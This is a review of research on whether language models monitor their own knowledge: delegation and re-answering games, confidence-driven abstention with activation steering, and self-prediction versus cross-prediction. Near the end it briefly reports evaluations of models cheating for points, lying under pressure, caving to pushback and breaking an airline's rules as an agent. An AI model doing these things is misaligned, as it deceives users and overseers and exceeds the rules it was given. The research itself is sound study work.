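Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5 without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3. Many were more likely to delegate questions they had missed, even after the controls, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. But the partial correlation between delegation and earlier correctness was never above 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four question sets.

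In the example with 100 questions, suppose a model delegated half of them, with a correlation of 0.3 between keeping a question and answering it correctly. It would get 65% right on those it kept. The team would score 57.5%, which is less than a third of the way from 50% to the possible 75%.

Entropy predicted delegation better. Most of the models that returned token probabilities showed a significant partial correlation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was nearly 0.5. Models that reasoned first showed weaker correlations, but they put nearly all the probability on one letter, which left little variation in entropy to correlate with their choices.

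A model that can judge its own answers and its teammate's ability well should score higher than it would by always answering alone or always delegating. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Its team scored 5.4 percentage points above the better of the two players on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points above on the short factual ones. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they had learned something from its record. But some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate that had got everything right.

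Cues in the questions also misled the models. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. According to *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently delegated questions whose answer was a person, though it did about as well on these as on others.

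Even so, the models' choices were more informative than their statements. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were of getting a question right, their ratings followed the surface cues more closely than their decisions to delegate did, and in most cases followed entropy less closely. When the prompt allowed it, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices. It gave its score on the first 50 questions as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, though nobody had told it the score.

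### Does delegating need a belief about one's beliefs?

First-order beliefs could be enough to explain delegation, as with the monkeys that declined memory tests. If the model's best candidate answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the teammate is right half the time, delegating is the better choice, whether or not the model represents the 40% as *its own* degree of belief. Entropy measures how evenly matched the candidate answers are, so it is unsurprising that it predicts delegation.

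An even simpler explanation is that T and the answer letters are competing outputs. When no answer letter has a high probability, the model may output T without having assessed anything. Hampton raised the same problem about animals that see the answer paddles and the opt-out paddle together.

To address this, Ackerman tested a version of the game in which the model first chooses only whether to answer or delegate, and sees the question again before giving its answer if it chooses to answer. The models he selected for this test generally still delegated more when their baseline entropy was high, although the effect was smaller. Competition between letters is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't rule out the first-order account, because a model can compute how good its best candidate is before it outputs anything.

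In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman says that some pattern of activity in a model, not necessarily a particular neuron, must function as the concept "I believe that X", and that nothing but such a concept must be able to explain the behaviour. Delegation does not meet the second condition. Ackerman also suggests that when developers train a model against false answers, its later layers learn to read a confidence signal from its earlier ones. But a system with only first-order beliefs would also need some way to make its choices depend on the strength of its evidence, so this mechanism would fit either account. Steering the confidence signal directly could at least show whether it causes the choice.

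Work on training models to predict their own accuracy gives the first-order account some support. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering, how much probability they would give to the correct option. On questions similar to those in training, the estimates tracked correctness. On less familiar questions, they mostly tracked how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were, an inverted and rescaled form of entropy.

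When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with correctness. The model was therefore overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. We would expect this if it was judging how far one candidate led the others. But Yax and colleagues had to train the models and read the estimates with a probe, so untrained delegation may work differently.

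The signal also may not be specific to the model that uses it. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard, and differed mainly in how easy a question had to seem before they said yes. Once Moran and Whiting allowed for differences in overall performance, a model's confidence predicted another model's results about as well as its own. Reasoning models seemed to do better in mathematics, but only because they tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

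Those were stated judgements, which Ackerman had already found to depend more on surface cues than delegation does. But the result suggests a weakness in his controls. He controlled for how many people would know an answer, but some questions are easy for people and hard for language models, so controlling for whether other language models got the question right would be stricter.

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* describes a related check. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the same record as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude's answers marked right or wrong, and predicted which new questions Claude would get right. These forecasts helped predict what Claude delegated, so some of its choices followed cues that an outsider could use. Claude's own baseline results still improved the prediction, which suggests that it also used information the outsider lacked. This information could simply have been the strength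 of its candidate answers. In slides for a conference talk, Ackerman (2026) adds that he cannot fully rule out another source, later training that taught models facts about what they know.

### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can identify which answer it would give, which is a different ability from recognising that it is unsure. The model gets a question from the baseline test with its own answer blanked out. It is told that the answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and that it must choose a different one. It can use this instruction only if it can work out what the missing answer was.

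Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is worded differently. As a control, Ackerman told them instead that their response had been lost in transmission and that they should choose again. The score compares the two rates of change:

score = (rate in the game − rate in the control) / (1 − rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A model scores 1 if it always changes its answer in the game, and 0 if being told it was wrong doesn't affect how often it changes its answers.

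Many recent models scored above 0, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A positive score could also come from a strategy that does not involve working out the earlier answer. Ackerman considered three such strategies and tested them on the multiple-choice questions, using models that returned token probabilities:

- A model might choose at random. It would then do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong.
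- It might choose an option that it finds implausible, in which case it would rarely switch to its original second choice.
- It might add noise to its decision, which would raise the entropy of its answers above the baseline level.

GPT-4o Mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) changed their answers on both question sets in ways that none of these strategies explained. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning (July 2025) did so on the science questions only. Since OpenAI made all three models that succeeded on both sets, Ackerman suspects that its training methods contributed to the result. GPT-5 did not return token probabilities, so he could not run the same checks on it.

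Another interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, gives figures for four models. If a model that changed its answer had chosen the new one at random, it would have picked its original second choice a third of the time.

| Model | Switched to second choice (science / factual) | Change in entropy (science / factual) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% / 70.8% | −0.39 / −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% / 73.1% | −0.16 / −0.07 |
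| Grok 3 | 71.1% / 60.5% | +0.10 / +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% / 60.6% | +0.19 / +0.30 |

Grok 3 and Gemini became less certain in the game, as they would if they were adding noise. Ackerman notes that this does not rule out self-modelling. A model can play perfectly and still fail the entropy test. Suppose it gives four options 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%. If it correctly identifies its original answer and excludes it, the others become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the entropy rises from about 0.6 to 1.6 bits.

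### Avoiding an answer one cannot see

A model can decide whether to delegate by judging how weak its best candidate answer is, but to re-answer it must know which answer to avoid. As with a bet on an earlier answer, it can find out by answering the question again. If B looks best this time, it avoids B.

Ackerman would not see this as cheating. He recommends much the same strategy to a person retaking an old test, who should see what answer comes to mind and avoid it if it was marked wrong. On his view, a model that does this has anticipated its own output and used that information to control what it says. A model that can output only a letter must also do this before it has written anything it could read back.

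This takes more ability than passing on hard questions, but it doesn't require a belief about a belief. The model could represent B as the best-supported option and follow a rule to avoid the best-supported option when told an answer was wrong. It would make the same choice if it represented B as what it *believes* or what it *said*.

The model may not need to assume that the earlier answer was its own. Suppose it gives A a 50% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance, and expects 70% of people to choose A and 15% to choose B. It then learns that somebody got the question wrong. If A is correct, 30% of people get it wrong, and if B is correct, 85% do. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of A and B are now proportional to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The model should switch to B, its second choice, because somebody's wrong answer is evidence that the popular answer is wrong.

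None of Ackerman's three alternatives covers this strategy, which would produce better-than-random accuracy on missed questions and frequent switches to the second choice. Researchers could test for it by adding a control in which they tell the model that *another* respondent's unseen answer was wrong. If the model changed its answer just as often, there would be no reason to think it was using information about itself. If it changed its answer more often when told its own was wrong, that would be better evidence that it was using such information, though it might just be more willing to obey a correction addressed to it.

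The models also changed their answers more often when they had been less certain in the baseline test. Someone who plays by imagining their own answer should show the opposite pattern, since they can be surest of what they said when the answer seemed obvious. Ackerman concludes that the models at least simulate themselves differently from people. Another possible explanation is that being told of an error weakened whichever option was leading, which changed the answer only when the lead was small.

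Models that did well in one game often did not do well in the other, which suggests that success in both does not come from a single ability to represent their own beliefs. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of self-modelling but was worse than GPT-4o at delegating. When Grok 3 delegated a short factual question, it sometimes mentioned what it would have answered, and this often matched its answer in the baseline test. Yet it did not change its short answers more often in the Second Chance Game than in the control.

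### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have rerun either game on models released in 2026, and it is unclear whether they would do better. In Ackerman's results, newer models generally did better. But *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 leading models on 524 items based on psychological experiments and found that the more accurate models tended to rank lower on metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also finds conflicting results across studies.

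Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in a different game. The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers. At the end of each scene, someone has to name what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns their team a point. In the self-knowledge task, the model's own character has to answer. If its character left the room before the end while others stayed behind, the model should spend half a point to ask its teammate. It should pass if its character saw the last object go in.

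None of the 28 models did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge task when they had to act without written reasoning, although the best matched people at judging what *other* characters knew. With written reasoning, several reached human level on the self-knowledge task as well. The difference remained when models were asked for a verbal answer instead of a move. Six models that had succeeded on at least some of the other tasks were right 95.0% of the time about what the teammate knew and 61.5% of the time about what their own character knew. When the prompt listed what each character knew, the models chose the right move in the self-knowledge task 91.9% of the time, so they could apply the rules.

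The Delegate Game involves a different kind of self-knowledge from the earlier games. In those games, the story states whether the model's character was in the room, so an outside reader could answer as well as the model, but nothing in a Delegate Game question states whether the model knows the answer. A model could delegate well even if it failed to keep track of its character. Its success at tracking other characters' beliefs would also be a poor reason to expect it to track its own beliefs.

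## Answering or abstaining: separating two kinds of confidence

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, models tended to pass on a question when their answer probabilities were evenly spread, but this correlation doesn't show that an internal confidence signal caused the choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for causation by changing the signal and checking whether this changed how often the model abstained. They also measured confidence both from the model's probabilities and from its own rating, and differences between the two may be evidence about higher-order beliefs.

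They turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, one of the tests Ackerman used, into four-option multiple-choice questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. They prompted GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B to output a single digit without reasoning first.

### Phase 1: confidence with no way to abstain

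In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. Token-based confidence is the probability a model gives to the digit it chooses. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers flattened them with a constant τ:

confidence in option *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ)

They chose τ using 1,000 other questions, so that answers with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1. If its raw probabilities are 97% for one option and 1% for each of the other three, its confidence in the first option is 97^(1/4.1) / (97^(1/4.1) + 3) = 3.05 / 6.05, or about 50%.

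*Verbal confidence* is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be correct. In a separate session, the model was given the question, the options and its earlier answer, and picked one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The researchers took both measurements before the model could abstain. Once it can abstain, that option takes probability away from the others, so low confidence in an answer might result from leaning towards abstaining rather than cause it.

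### Phase 2: adding the option to abstain

In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts abstention from Phase 1 confidence and the difficulty of the question:

log-odds of abstaining = β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty

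They estimate that GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. The abstention rate changed gradually around this point, from about 73% when confidence was 20 points lower to about 27% when it was 20 points higher. The 77% is only approximate, because the coefficients they report for a formula with confidence alone imply a 50% abstention point of 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%.

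The evidence that confidence is linked to abstention is stronger than the evidence for where the threshold lies. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and features of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any of these.

For the other three models, they measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. This controlled for questions that language models in general find hard, a control that Ackerman's games lacked. Confidence still predicted abstention in all three models, so the models were not just avoiding questions that GPT-4o also tended to miss.

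This phase does not require the models to have beliefs about their own knowledge. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the models to choose 5 if they saw no clearly correct answer. A model that gives Sugeno a 40% chance and the others less could choose 5 because it doubts that any of the four people received the award, which is a belief about the award.

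### Phase 3: steering the signal

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations as it answered 500 questions with the option to abstain. They built the steering pattern from 50 other questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In 25 of them, its best answer was far ahead of abstaining (average confidence of 64% against 12%), and in the other 25 it was barely ahead (29% against 27%). The pattern was the first group's average activations minus the second group's. Adding it should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it less confident.

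Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised that rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through another variable it changes. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes. Analysts estimate how much each dose lowers blood pressure, then how much each point of reduction cuts stroke risk among people on the same dose. Multiplying the two gives the part of the drug's effect that passes through blood pressure.

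The analysis tested whether steering affected abstention by shifting confidence from abstaining to the best answer. Each unit of steering increased this shift by about 0.11, and each unit of shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a reduction of 0.55, which is 67% of the total reduction of 0.82. Steering produced another 26% by changing the *policy*, the rule that determines how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

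Steering also had a direct effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total. The three percentages add up to more than 100% because separate effects on log-odds do not sum to the total effect.

A more serious problem is that the confidence shift includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma output the most probable digit, so it abstained when 5, the option to abstain, was more probable than every answer. On average, the best answer started 12 points ahead of abstaining. Two units of low-confidence steering moved this gap by about 21 points, which put abstaining about 9 points ahead. A large mediated effect is therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the steering changed inside the model.

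Phase 3 shows that this pattern of activations affects abstention, but not that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers built the pattern by comparing answering with abstaining, so it could represent a readiness to abstain. They could check this by applying the same steering in Phase 1, where there is no option to abstain, and seeing whether confidence in the answers changes.

### Phase 4: instructing the model when to abstain

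In Phase 4, the researchers told models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was right, and to answer only if that probability was above a threshold *T*. Otherwise, the models were to output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. The researchers varied *T* from 0% to 100%.

Both the threshold and Phase 1 confidence strongly affected whether GPT-4o abstained. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

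*T*₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives 144 − 97.6 = 46.4%. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, the even point would have been 80%. With the threshold set at 70%, it should have answered, but the fitted rule predicts that it would abstain about 68% of the time. At 60% confidence, the even point is only about 10%.

GPT-4o was therefore more cautious than instructed, assuming it compared the confidence measured in Phase 1 with the threshold. If its silent estimate was instead 46% whenever the researchers measured 80%, it was following the instructions correctly. Yamin and colleagues' medical test has the same ambiguity. The offer of help from an all-knowing model may also have made abstaining more attractive.

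The number 1.80 means that one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold. The figure was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma rarely abstained with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They had measured its Phase 1 confidence beforehand, so that was the same for every paraphrase, but its tendency to abstain depended heavily on the wording.

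### The same confidence, different policies

Two models can be equally sure of an answer and still differ in whether they give it. In Phase 2, DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions and Gemma on 27%, although DeepSeek had been more accurate in Phase 1 (68% against 55%). The fitted confidence level at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma, so at 60% confidence DeepSeek would usually abstain and Gemma would usually answer.

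Newer models also differ in how often they answer when they lack the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

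A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing more, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate can also change a lot while knowledge stays about the same, as it did between two earlier Google models. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower. Out of 100 questions, that is about 39 wrong answers for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

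Grading may be one source of such policies. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing raises the expected score even at 10% confidence. If a wrong answer loses a point, answering with confidence *p* adds *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so it raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%. Two models trained under these different schemes could both have a 40% degree of belief in an answer, yet one would give it and the other would abstain.

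The hallucination rate alone can't separate policy from belief, because some of a model's wrong answers may be guesses and others may be mistakes it was sure about. Telling these apart requires a confidence measure like the one in Phase 1 and a record of which questions the model declined to answer.

### The less accurate measure still predicts abstention

Verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token-based confidence did. The table shows this as concordance, the score Smolin and Wilder used, which here is how often each measure was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. The last two columns show how well each measure, combined with the other controls, predicted abstention in Phase 2, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

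| Model | Correctness: token-based | Correctness: verbal | Abstention: token-based | Abstention: verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

In all four models, adding either measure to the other improved the prediction. For GPT-4o, using both raised the figure to 0.215. Combining the measures also improved the prediction for all four models in Phase 4, although verbal confidence added very little for DeepSeek.

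Kumaran and colleagues, including Nathaniel Daw, interpret this using Fleming and Daw's distinction between first-order and second-order confidence. Token-based confidence resembles the first-order kind, because it comes from the same probabilities as the answer. A verbal rating resembles the second-order kind, because the model has to evaluate an answer that the prompt presents as its own. If the rating helps predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities, abstention may depend partly on a second-order evaluation.

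They describe the results as consistent with a second-order account, not as proof of one. One reason is that a model can rate its answer without thinking about itself. The new session contains the earlier answer as text but none of the activations that produced it. A model could read "Sugeno" and estimate how likely he is to have received the award, just as it would if someone else had suggested him.

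Probes trained on Gemma's activations from just before it answered also explained 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence. Part of the verbal rating therefore comes from information the model had before it answered, although evaluating the answer may also contribute.

### Two noisy readings of one signal

A first-order account can explain why a worse measure still helps. Suppose a model has a single signal, *s*, of how strong the evidence for its answer is, and abstains when *s* is low. Token-based confidence is *s* plus some noise, and verbal confidence is *s* plus more noise. Verbal confidence still adds information about *s* because its errors differ from those of token-based confidence.

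Let *s* have a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 1 in the token-based measure and 4 in the verbal one. If all these are independent and normally distributed, the two measures have a correlation of 1 / √(2 × 5) ≈ 0.32, close to the 0.32 to 0.43 that the researchers found. Token-based confidence explains 50% of the variance in *s*, verbal confidence explains 20%, and together they explain

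1 − 1 / (1 + 1/1 + 1/4) ≈ 56%

So verbal confidence would predict correctness less well and still improve the prediction of abstention, without any second-order signal.

This simple version does not fit all the data, because it implies that the noisier measure should be worse at predicting both correctness and abstention. Gemma's verbal confidence was worse than the other measure at predicting correctness but better at predicting abstention. For GPT-4o, the two measures predicted abstention about equally well, even though one was much better at predicting correctness. Verbal confidence therefore seems to share something with abstention that has little to do with correctness.

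### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, looked for this shared part in eight models, including four that reason before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In another session, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

Verbal confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average on the 0.5-to-1 scale. To find out why, Kumaran took the four models that did not reason and removed the part of their verbal confidence that token-based confidence could predict. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects how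 ready a model is to commit to an answer.

This counts against the idea that verbal confidence contains extra, accurate evidence about the answer, but not against every first-order account. Suppose a familiar-looking name makes an answer seem more plausible, which affects both the confidence rating and the decision to answer. Removing token-based confidence would leave the effect of familiarity, which predicts abstention but not correctness. This would require only a mistaken belief about the award, not a belief about that belief. A learned habit of sounding cautious on certain topics could produce the same pattern.

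Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after its answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The probes scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later abstain and 0.66 at predicting whether its answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the score for abstention was only 0.68. The signal therefore developed between the end of the question and the end of the answer, but this comparison does not show whether it came from reading the options or from choosing one. Only a signal that came from choosing would suggest that the model was evaluating its own choice.

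Steering gave some causal evidence. Kumaran took the pattern of activations associated with verbal confidence, removed the part it shared with token-based confidence, and used the rest to steer Gemma 4. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This avoids one weakness of Phase 3, because the pattern did not come from comparing answers with abstentions. But the pattern might still represent general caution rather than an evaluation of the answer.

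### Isolating a second-order signal

To test whether token-based and verbal confidence are just two noisy readings of one signal, researchers could measure the first-order signal more accurately. They could ask each question ten times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and average the token-based confidence in the original answer. In the example above, if each reading has independent noise, the average would explain 90.9% of the variance in *s*, and adding verbal confidence would raise this to only 91.1%. If verbal confidence still clearly improved the prediction of abstention, noise in a single signal could not explain the improvement.

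To test whether the choice itself affects confidence, researchers could use questions where two options are almost equally probable. Suppose a model gives Sugeno and Tanaka 45% each. If it samples its answer at random, the computation before the answer is the same whichever name it picks. In a later session, the researchers would show the model its answer and ask how likely Sugeno is to be correct. A first-order account predicts the same rating whichever name the model picked. Fleming and Daw's second-order account predicts a higher rating if the model picked Sugeno, because its choice is evidence about what it knew.

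The rating might also rise because the model keeps it consistent with an answer labelled as its own. To test this, the researchers could tell the model that it gets 90% of such questions right, or only 30%. If the model uses its choice as evidence, it should give the choice more weight at 90%. If it is only keeping its responses consistent, there is no reason to expect this difference. The researchers could also attribute the same answer to another respondent with the same record. If the ratings stay the same, the model may be reasoning about how answers arise, but there is no sign that it has special access to how its own answers arise.

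Researchers also need a separate control for general caution. After steering a model towards low verbal confidence, they could offer it a bet that doesn't depend on its confidence in its own answers, such as drawing a red ball from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. If the model declines this bet more often than it did before steering, the steering has probably made it more cautious. If it accepts the bet as often but abstains from more questions, caution is a less likely explanation. The researchers would then need to check whether its Phase 1 probabilities had changed, since weaker evidence for its answers would also make it abstain.

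## Predicting one's own behaviour: does a model know itself better than others do?

A model that abstains at the right moments may be using information that only it has, or information that any other model could get from the same question. To check, researchers can have a second model learn about the first, then compare how well the first predicts its own behaviour (*self-prediction*) with how well the second predicts it (*cross-prediction*). If the first model does better than an equally informed second model, it has some privileged access to information about itself. If the second does just as well, the first model's self-predictions may still be accurate, but there is no evidence that they rely on private information.

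### A model trained to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave this test its standard form in *Looking Inward*. They took prompts such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked a model for the second letter of the completion it would give. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether its next number in a sequence would be odd or even, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The questions were about properties of the answer because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt.

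Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. Training the second model on more examples hardly improved its predictions.

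In another experiment, the researchers trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new training in self-prediction. This also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have predicted the old behaviour more often.

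The advantage had limits. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name they would give a story's main character or the length of their response. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

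Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*. It works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures, since a model can compute "Fuji" before it outputs anything but has to write a film review word by word.

A more recent test found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for edits to a prompt that changed a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called a and b. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Training improved the predictions, but the other model did as well as the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues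 note that Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage in a related task, where the edit removed a hint planted in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Near-twins and thermometers

A model might also predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can simply because the outsider is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with closely related ones. Some of their 21 open models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical variant, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other. They also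 asked each model which sentence was better.

Song and colleagues found that a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only about 0.03 lower. Once they adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, they found no extra effect of the two being the same model. They got similar results when models chose between two possible next words, even in strings of random words.

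The adjustment could hide some real access, though. Suppose model A reads its reports off its own probabilities, with random errors. Its reports will then fit model B only as far as the two models are alike:

*r*(A's reports, B's probabilities) = *r*(A's reports, A's probabilities) × *r*(A's probabilities, B's probabilities)

If A's reports correlate at 0.2 with its own probabilities, and the two models' probabilities correlate at 0.9, A's reports will correlate at 0.18 with B's probabilities. The similarity between the models accounts for the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.18, so an analysis that adjusts for it finds no extra effect. The grammar experiment offers better evidence against access, because the correlation between reports and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. When asked to judge sentences, the models largely did not use the probabilities they would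 use to write them.

A model can also report an internal setting correctly by using evidence that others can see. A model's *sampling temperature* controls how randomly it picks each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had a Gemini model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It judged correctly in their examples. They count this as a "lightweight" form of introspection because the temperature helped cause the accurate report.

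Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can say whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. In their tests, four models nearly always judged their sampling temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement beat chance.

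Song and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. A system introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with equal or less computation. The process can make mistakes, as long as a third party using no more computation would make more.

Taken literally, this criterion rules out much of what Binder and colleagues measured. Anyone able to run Llama can ask it to complete "Near the summits of Mount" and read the second letter of its output. This takes no more work than asking Llama to predict that letter, and is far more accurate. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the earlier result as evidence of privileged access. Whether it counts depends on whether the outsider may run the model or has only a record of its behaviour.

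### How much of a model's behaviour is its own

People often want to know how a model tends to behave across many situations, rather than the second letter of one answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including giving in to pushback, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent. The study used nine models and ran three leading ones both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve versions.

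Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an exam subject, and the test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user insists on a wrong one. Good predictions correlate with these rates across subjects, so they identify the subjects where the model gives in most.

If all models give in more on law than on chemistry, a model can predict its own behaviour without knowing anything special about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model:

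model-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / *c*)²

Here *r*_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given that each measured rate comes from a limited number of samples. If *r*_pool is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. The measured share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because mostly the same subjects are hard for different models, and as high as 97% for rule-breaking by agents. Models may be unable to report some of this variation, so the share is an upper limit on what there was for them to know.

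The researchers then asked for predictions, giving either only a description of the situation or the exact test questions. The table shows the average correlation between these predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

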